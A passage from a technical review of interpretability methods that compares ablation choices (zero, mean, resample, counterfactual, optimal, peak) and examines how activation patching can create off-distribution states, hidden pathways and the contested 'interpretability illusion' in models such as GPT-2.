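where [*a* > 5] is 1 if *a* is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise. The value *u* comes from elsewhere in the network and is independent of *s*. Both signs of *s* are equally likely, and so are both signs of *u*.

In normal use, *a* is either 9 or 11, so the condition always holds and the output is *u* + *s*. The component supplies one piece of information, *s*. It also supplies a constant, 10, which keeps the gate for *u* open. The three simplest ablations change the output as follows:

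- **Zero ablation** closes the gate, and the output is −10 on every input. The change is −10 − *u* − *s*, and its mean square is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110.
- **Resample ablation** swaps *s* for the value from another input. Half the time the two values are the same, and otherwise they differ by 2, so the mean square is 2.
- **Mean ablation** sets *a* to 10. The gate stays open and the output is *u*. The change is −*s*, with a mean square of 1.

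Losing *s* raises the error by 1, and only this increase reflects the information that the component supplies. Zero ablation raises the error by a further 109, of which 9 comes from losing *u* and 100 from losing the constant in the second term. Someone using only zero ablation might conclude that this component computes *u*. Resampling raises the error twice as much as mean ablation because it often inserts the wrong *s* instead of none. This factor of two appears whenever the later computation is linear and the measure is squared error.

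The result of counterfactual ablation here depends on each input's partner. If the partner has the opposite *s*, the output always changes by 2, so the mean squared change is 4. If the partner differs only in *u*, the output does not change.

The loss of *u* under zero ablation resembles the loss of a permissive input to a brain area. The finch's HVC needed input from Nif to bring its neurons to threshold, and the gate needs the constant 10. In both cases, a computation fails because it has lost something that carries no information about the task, though nobody has established that the two failures are the same. HVC recovered within days, whereas the threshold in the network stays at 5 however often the experimenter repeats the ablation. In the network, the experimenter can also easily keep the constant and remove only the information, which muscimol or light can't do in a brain.

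Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacements on a common scale. They take pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one, and record a component's activation on both. If *m* is the midpoint of the two activations, a replacement *v* for the activation on prompt *x*, whose partner is *x′*, has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a(x')-a(x)}$$

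A dose of 1 is the prompt's own activation, −1 is its partner's, and 0 favours neither answer. In the invented network the midpoint is 10. Replacing *a* with zero is therefore a dose of −10 when *a* is 11, which is ten times the partner's signal, and a dose of +10 when *a* is 9, which is ten times the input's own signal. An activation of zero favours neither answer only if the midpoint is zero. Ahmad and colleagues show the same problem in a neuron of the language model Gemma-2-9B-it, where zero ablation and mean ablation both give different doses on different prompts.

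### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can impair a network. Deletion removes information about the input that later components would have used, while spoofing inserts false information. Later components may then respond as they would to a different input, or the false information may conflict with information from the intact components. Such a conflict puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and its output may make no sense.

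Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, and its loss would be about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's activation with the one from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete certainty, and its loss is infinite.

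This example also shows why off-distribution states are not quite the right concern, since the classifier fails even though its component holds a natural activation. Many unnatural states are also harmless. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one of them, so changing one almost always creates a combination that no input would produce. Li and Janson point out that this does no harm if the later components respond to the replacement as they would have to the original.

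Training a network with dropout can make zero mean "missing". Dropout sets the outputs of random units to zero during training, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then accurately measure the effect of deleting a component. But the retrained network is not the one the researcher wanted to understand. Dropout also tends to make the network store the same information in many places, which makes it harder to say what any one component does.

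### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson propose a different solution, which leaves the network as it is and searches for the least harmful constant. Let *f*(*x*) be the intact network's output and let *L* measure how far the ablated network's output is from it. The optimal constant is

$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_{C\leftarrow r}(x),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

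The optimal loss gap is the average loss that remains with this constant. For language models, *L* is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Li and Janson have no general formula for the constant, so they start from the component's mean and improve it with gradient descent.

They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than this one. Let *g*(*r*) be the average loss when the constant *r* replaces the activation on every input. Any other total ablation uses some replacement *R*, which may be fixed or random but doesn't depend on the input. Its loss gap is therefore an average of values of *g*, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest value that *g* takes:

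$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big] \;\ge\; \min_r g(r) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The proof requires *R* to be independent of the input. If *R* depended on the input, each replacement would be paired with its own selection of inputs, and the loss on that selection could be lower than *g*(*R*). The result therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the optimal gap must come from spoofing, because every total ablation removes all the component's information about the input. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, because if a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no replacement value that has a neutral effect on later components.

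In the invented network, the optimal constant is 10, the same as the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is always optimal for squared error if the later computation is linear in the activation and the way it uses the activation does not depend on the activation's value. Otherwise the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose that a component outputs 1 and −1 equally often, and that later components use only the square of its output. The square is always 1, so the component supplies no information. But mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which changes the result on every input. Resampling, or using a constant of 1, would leave the result unchanged.

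To measure how large the differences are in practice, Li and Janson ablated all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, an early language model that researchers often study because it is small. They ablated one component at a time. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation in a typical component, and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

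The choice of replacement also affects which components seem important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with that from counterfactual ablation. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where good partners exist, because the partners share most of their words and the replacement rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These correlations support optimal ablation only to the extent that the counterfactual ranking can be trusted.

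Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero therefore corrects much of the ranking but leaves much of the spoofing. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the gap under counterfactual ablation, but averaged over all components it was about an eighth as large (0.0035 against 0.0296). A minority of components must account for most of the difference between the two methods.

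Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to study how a larger model, GPT-2-XL, recalls facts. In an earlier method by Meng and colleagues, the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for the words "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about the tower's location, then restores one group of components at a time to see which bring back "Paris". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary word vectors. Adding it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing those vectors with an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%.

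The contributions of different layers also stood out more clearly with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five such layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson measured recovery on prompts they had not used to fit the constant. Clearer differences between layers aren't necessarily more accurate, but noise could blur those differences if it leaves part of the subject in place.

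### Can a fitted constant hide importance?

The optimal constant contains no information about the current input, but the experimenter has fitted it to the task, which can make a component look less important than it is. Suppose one component alone decides whether a model answers yes or no, and the intact model says yes to 90% of the prompts. With the best constant, the model gives yes a probability of 90% every time. The loss gap is then 0.33, less than half what it would be if the two answers were equally common. This figure correctly describes the average loss on this task, but it is not evidence that the component has only a small part in the decision.

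Fitting might also find a constant that makes the network solve the task in another way. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk, particularly where several paths through the network could lead to the same answer. They consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many unused mechanisms for the same task would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for circuits than for single components, because when they test a circuit, they fit constants for all the components that feed a removed connection at the same time, and each component has many numbers to adjust at each token position. Testing on new prompts can show whether the constants suit only the prompts they were fitted on, but not whether they activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

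Their own circuit results can be read either way. They compared circuits of 1,000 edges on the IOI task, where an edge carries one component's output to another. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the loss was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal ablation is certain to give some improvement for any given circuit, because its constants are chosen to minimise the loss.

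A comparison with circuits that other researchers had identified by hand is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manually identified IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, a computer search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual circuit and losses 84–85% lower. The detailed work behind the manual circuit suggests that it contains most of the important components. If it does, optimal ablation gives the more sensible score. But the researchers who identified that circuit had also used ablations, so it isn't an independent standard.

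Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, offer a less favourable comparison. They used a fast method to score the edges of several models and then tested the circuits made up of the highest-scoring edges. Circuits found with counterfactual ablation did better than those found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored alike. On the IOI task in GPT-2-small, for example, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the whole model's was 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with the optimal constant. (Lower is better, and random circuits scored 0.75.)

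This is weak evidence against optimal ablation, for two reasons. First, Mueller and colleagues evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which they note favours circuits found in the same way. Second, counterfactual ablation showed no advantage on a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could compare the edges directly with the right answer. On that model, the counterfactual version of the same method scored 0.73, slightly below mean ablation at 0.78 and optimal ablation at 0.77 (higher is better). This is only one model, and the differences are small.

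The benchmark also tested a simplified form of optimal ablation. Li and Janson fit the constants and choose the circuit together, because the best constant for a component depends on which other components remain. This required too much compute for Mueller and colleagues, so they fitted the constants in advance. They also tested Li and Janson's circuit-finding algorithm, but with counterfactual ablation instead of optimal constants. The algorithm came close to the best score on the IOI task in GPT-2-small (0.03 against 0.02), but not on multiple-choice questions in another small model, Qwen-2.5 (0.20 against 0.05).

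Later work has taken up optimal ablation only in part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it as an alternative, but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation to check them. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) applies the idea to pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing units. It avoids the slow search by approximating the loss as a quadratic function of the unit's activation, which gives a formula for the best constant:

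$$c^{*} = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,a_i}{\sum_i h_i} - \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here *a* is the unit's activation on example *i*, *g* is the slope of the loss as the activation changes, and *h* is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. The first term is an average weighted toward examples where the loss curves more sharply, and the second corrects for any overall slope. If the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel out, the formula gives the ordinary mean. The approximation is most reliable for small changes in activation, so it may fail for components whose natural values are far apart.

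### No simple replacement is always the gentlest

Optimal ablation is by definition the least damaging form of total ablation, but it requires fitting a replacement value. Researchers who want to avoid this have to choose among simpler methods, none of which has been shown to work best in every setting.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that setting a unit in an image classifier to its mean activation did more damage than setting it to zero, so they used zeros for all their ablations. A likely reason is that units in these networks output zero whenever their total input is negative. Zero is therefore a common value that indicates the feature is absent, whereas the mean would indicate on every image that the feature is partly present.

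Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most of the neurons they examined had activations centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks, neither at zero. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, so they propose peak ablation, which sets the neuron to its most common value. Like Li and Janson, they expect an ablation to do harm both by removing information and by adding disturbance, and they expect the disturbance to grow as the replacement value gets further from the default.

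They tested this on three language models and an image model called ViT, by replacing the activations of randomly chosen attention neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when they had replaced half of them:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
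| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation reduced performance the least in the three language models, though its lead over mean ablation was small. In ViT, the choice between peak, mean and zero mattered less than the choice of neurons. The ranking of the methods also changed with the share of neurons replaced. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons replaced, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak.

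Resampling did poorly partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, computer-generated text or random pixels. Most of these are much stranger than the usual source, which is another prompt from the same task. Even so, in the heavily damaged RoBERTa, replacements from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method.

The choice between zero and the mean sometimes hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages the weights of a small language model instead of its activations. Replacing the damaged weights with the average of the whole weight matrix had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, because that average is tiny compared with the weights it replaces. Using the average of each row or column made the model's text vary more. A researcher can check how far the mean is from zero before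 choosing between them.

### The choice partly defines the task

The replacement matters even more in tests of whole circuits, where the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and sees how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the best-known example, the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2-small. Its faithfulness is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits, with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the same difference in the whole model:

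$$\text{faithfulness} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference in the whole model}}$$

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They replaced each component outside the circuit with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and found that the score could rise above 100% or fall below zero:

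- They replaced the mean with the activation from a single sentence with unrelated names. This gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
- They ablated edges instead of components. A replaced component changes what all later components read, while a replaced edge changes what only one of them reads. Scores were substantially higher.
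- They ablated components at every token position, instead of sparing the positions at which the circuit uses them. Scores were lower.

The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit used edges and specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, which means the circuit alone favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. A high score from one method can't show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour if an equally reasonable method gives such a different result.

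Some of this sensitivity has nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to explain. Faithfulness rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean activation. It also depended on whether the researcher averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage, or calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. If the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2, the first method gives a faithfulness of 100% and the second gives 137.5%. Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit could score well on average without matching the model on many of them.

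Other differences in score arise because the ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose workings were known because a compiler had produced its weights from a program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every text of the same length, like the constant 10 in the invented network. Resampling leaves this information in place, so the edge seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge seems essential.

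An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and judged that all three missed part of the correct circuit. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, but the study compared their results with the circuit the model needs under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared them with the circuit needed under resampling, and applied all three methods to edges, each method found that circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

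The same applies to the IOI circuit. Every sentence should be completed with a name, so the components that lead the model to produce a name may give nearly the same signal each time. Mean ablation would then preserve that signal and test only how the model selects between names. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who also want to include the mechanism that leads the model to produce a name. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that in counterfactual ablation, if the partner sentence contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one.

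This need not contradict Li and Janson's argument that optimal ablation is the one right way to measure importance, because their definition also depends on the choice of inputs. If every input should be completed with a name, a constant can preserve that fact without hurting performance, and the optimal gap measures only what varies between the sentences. Li and Janson have shown which replacement is least harmful for a given set of inputs, but researchers still have to choose the set.

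Zero ablation is a crude way of widening the task, because it also removes every other constant part of the activation. In Li and Janson's measurements, most of the damage it causes is spoofing. Replacing the activation with its mean over ordinary text, where the next word is usually not a name, would be more selective. It would remove much of the signal that a name is due and keep what the component contributes to all text.

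There is often no single correct replacement, so it helps to know whether a finding depends on the one chosen. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats its analysis of the IOI task with zeros, means, resampled activations and normally distributed random values. The score for removing one attention head at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. But the paper reports that its own ranking of the heads, which also considers their effects after other heads are removed, stayed stable.

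*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares the chosen components with random ones. In one model, keeping eight of the chosen components at a position and setting all the others there to zero still produced the same token, while keeping eight random components never did in 115 predictions. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters, but it doesn't show that eight would be enough with a replacement other than zero.

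## Can an intervention make a network use pathways it never uses by itself?

A replacement activation can be off-distribution, meaning that the network never reaches that state on natural inputs, even if every number in it comes from a natural input. Such a state may be harmless, but it may also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these can produce the change in behaviour that the experimenter predicted.

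This is harder to notice than what happened to Otchy and colleagues' rats, whose lever skill visibly broke down when light added activity to their motor cortex. When a network's answer changes as predicted, the intervention looks successful even if it disturbed the network.

### How mixing natural activations creates an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain the problem with a circle. Suppose that a component outputs two numbers, and that its natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*. Take one activation at the right edge of the disc and another at the top, measured from the centre:

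$$u = (r,\,0), \qquad v = (0,\,r)$$

If an experimenter patches the first coordinate of *u* into *v*, the result is (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is about 41% further out than any natural activation. The problem is not confined to such extreme points. If the natural activations cover the disc evenly and the experimenter picks pairs at random, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

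This happens because the two coordinates constrain each other. In the disc, a large first coordinate occurs only with a small second one, but patching can pair it with a large one. Grant and colleagues prove that patching is guaranteed to stay inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others, which is rarely true of real activations.

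Patching whole components does not avoid the problem, because the replacement may still conflict with the activations of the intact components.

### Three common methods

To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods that researchers use on language models:

- **Mean-difference patching.** The experimenter averages the activations for each of two conditions and adds the difference between the averages to an activation, to move it from one condition to the other.
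- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The experimenter puts this reconstruction back into the model in place of the original.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS).** The experimenter has a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as which of two names came first. DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations that behave like this variable. It looks for directions such that swapping the activation along them between two prompts changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. The model's own weights stay fixed.

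The team compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set have to move, on average, to match the other set. All three methods produced larger distances than the baseline, which was the distance between two sets of natural activations. For the sparse autoencoder, this difference is entirely error, because a reconstruction is supposed to match the original activation.

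Grant and colleagues stress that these distances don't invalidate the methods or their findings. A large shift in one direction may have no effect on later layers, while a small shift in another may affect them strongly. They also mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, where large departures from natural activations would be unsurprising.

### A network small enough to check by hand

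A small network that Grant and colleagues constructed shows how an unnatural activation can mislead. It takes an activation of four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and feeds them to three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
z_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
z_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a score above 0 means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation and adds the difference, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], to each B activation.

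| Activation | Values | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
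| Average of A | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch works in both cases, since both scores rise above 0. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The patch activates this unit by lowering *h*₄ from 0 to −0.5, a value *h*₄ never takes naturally. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had supplied what normally makes the network answer A.

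In case 2 the score comes from the first unit, which also responds to one of the natural A activations, but here too the reason is unusual. The contributions of *h*₁ and *h*₂ add up to 0.5, just enough to cancel the −0.5 in the formula. The remaining 0.25 comes from *h*₄, which is above 0 only in natural activations from class B.

The last row shows the average of the two A activations. Each activation scores above 0, but their average scores 0, so the network does not classify it as A. Mean ablation can likewise produce an unnatural state by averaging natural activations.

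### Harmless divergence, hidden pathways and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues call an activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations of the class that it is supposed to represent. Some divergence has no effect at all. If the next layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, some changes δ may satisfy *W*δ = 0, so that

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh$$

These changes make up the null space of *W*. They do not alter the layer's output, so they cannot affect anything that depends on that output.

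Divergence can also be harmless because a later layer uses only part of the information in a number. Suppose the layer responds only to whether the number is positive, and the number is 2 on some inputs and 5 on others. Patching the 2 into an input that normally has the 5 may create a combination that never occurs without the patch, but the output stays the same because both numbers are positive.

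The third unit in the small network is what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention and affects behaviour.

A hidden pathway may also have consequences that appear only in other contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the network with three outputs, for classes A, B and C, and a number *c* that represents the context:

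$$y_A = z_1 + z_2 + 0.5z_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = z_3 + c - 1$$

The largest output wins, and A wins a tie with B. On natural inputs the third unit is inactive, so class C can win only if *c* is above 1.25. After the patch to case 1 of class B, the third unit is at 0.5, and the outputs are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and *c* − 0.5 for C. When *c* is 0 the answer is A, and the patch seems to work. When *c* is 1 the answer is C, which no natural input would produce in that context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible.

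Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The patch to case 1 is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer A, at least in the contexts tested, but not that the network uses the same computation to recognise natural members of class A.

Even a change in the null space can mislead if the claim is about individual weights or an intermediate layer, because it may alter the steps that lead to the final output without altering the output itself. But an experimenter may want to make such a change deliberately, to check that it has no effect. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

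### Patching a direction instead of a component

Hidden pathways are a particular concern when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. Features often correspond to directions in the activation, not to whole components, so a researcher may want to transfer one direction and leave the rest alone. If **v** is a vector of length 1, patching from input *A* into input *B* along **v** gives

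$$\mathbf{a}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

For this to change the answer, the two inputs must differ along **v**, and a change along **v** must be able to affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that **v** can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

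- **A disconnected direction** varies with the feature, but nothing later in the network responds to it.
- **A dormant direction** can affect the output, but it hardly varies on natural inputs.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does almost nothing, but patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

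Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the sum of the first two directions changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would give the same output, but here the third number stays at 1.

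### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2-small on the indirect object identification task, where the answer is the name that occurs only once in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

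The researchers used DAS to search for one direction that carries this position signal, both in the hidden neurons of that MLP block and in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, and their main measure was the percentage of this preference that the patch removed. At 100% the model no longer prefers either name on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong one.

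| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part of it | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the later heads respond to | 127.5% | 63.1% |

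Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within that activation removed almost half of the preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test, which suggests that it does carry the signal. The tests used names and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data, so the directions were not simply fitted to the training examples.

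The structure of an MLP block makes such directions easy to find. In GPT-2-small, the block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Those dimensions can still vary with the position of the names, because the block reads that information from the residual stream. The remaining dimensions can write to almost any direction in the stream, including the one that later heads respond to.

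Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. As a check, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence, because a block with random weights can't have learned to carry the position signal.

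The effect may also explain why researchers could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. They used ROME, a method that changes a fact the model recalls, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by adjusting the weights of one MLP block. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2-XL, patching along one direction closely approximates such an edit. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the new answer gained almost no probability. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, so its success does not show where the model stored the original fact.

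### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a feature may also have a disconnected part. If so, a direction could lose much of its effect when that part is removed and still represent the feature faithfully.

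They support this with the network that copies its input, where the third hidden number clearly carries the signal. Patching only the relevant part of that number's direction, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the right direction would count as illusory by that test.

This result depends on the length of the vector. The relevant part of the direction has a length of only about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Applying both versions to both directions gives these outputs:

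| Direction | Patched in full | Relevant part, original length | Relevant part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of disconnected and dormant | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes it. Their wider point still holds for this network, because neither version of the test distinguishes the misleading direction from the others. With rescaling, every direction that can affect the output must pass, because the output is a single number and only one line in the hidden space affects it. The MLP block in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

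Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the patch has removed half the model's preference, but the answer is the same. They prefer to count how often the answer changes as predicted, and consider a rate of 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure.

But GPT-2's preference is much stronger than in that example. It favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on a typical prompt, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers this to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with such an effect would together reverse the answer. A component may still matter even if intervening on it changes few answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, every attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when they searched it alone, but two of those heads were the most important when they searched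 all the heads together.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT-2-XL replace one recalled fact with another. The experiment fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction trained and tested on the same pair can succeed just by producing the second answer, so its success may not be evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

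Another possible explanation is that the MLP block does carry the signal, but in two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal on every natural input. Patching *h*₂ from [3, 3, −1, −1] into [1, 1, 1, 1] changes the output from 1 to −1, which is exactly what the first activation would produce. Yet on natural inputs the output depends only on *h*₃ and *h*₄.

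Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such cancellation in GPT-2. They think it unlikely because, by their argument, a similar direction should exist in every MLP block between two communicating components, and they would be surprised if all those blocks took part in the task. They also admit that they have no general definition of a true explanation by which to judge another one illusory.

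Wu and colleagues largely agree with Makelov and colleagues about the facts. When they repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream changed 70% of the answers and the one in the MLP changed 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. They would regard a well-supported case of the effect as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the reply, describe variation along dormant directions as a form of divergence. Makelov and colleagues' warning is justified for claims about what a network normally does, but the term "illusion" is too harsh if the aim is to find out what the network can do when someone intervenes on it.

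### Keeping interventions closer to natural activations

One remedy is to move a patched activation to the nearest point in the region that natural activations occupy. When Grant and colleagues do this in their small network, using the region between the two A activations, class B no longer turns into class A. They conclude that the original effect came from divergence.

However, the nearest point to each patched activation is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], the average that scores 0. Every other point between the two A activations scores above 0. If case 1 made up 60% of class A instead of half, the same procedure would end at [0.6, 0.4, 1, 0], which scores 0.05, and the network would answer A. Filling in the space between natural activations can therefore create states as unnatural as the ones it is meant to remove.

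Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units a patch switches on. This would reveal the third unit in case 1 but miss the unusual role of *h*₄ in case 2. In a more thorough procedure, they take the difference between the patched activation and its nearest natural approximation, add it to many other activations and check whether the output changes. This flags both patches in the small network, but it can still miss effects in contexts that the experimenter didn't include.

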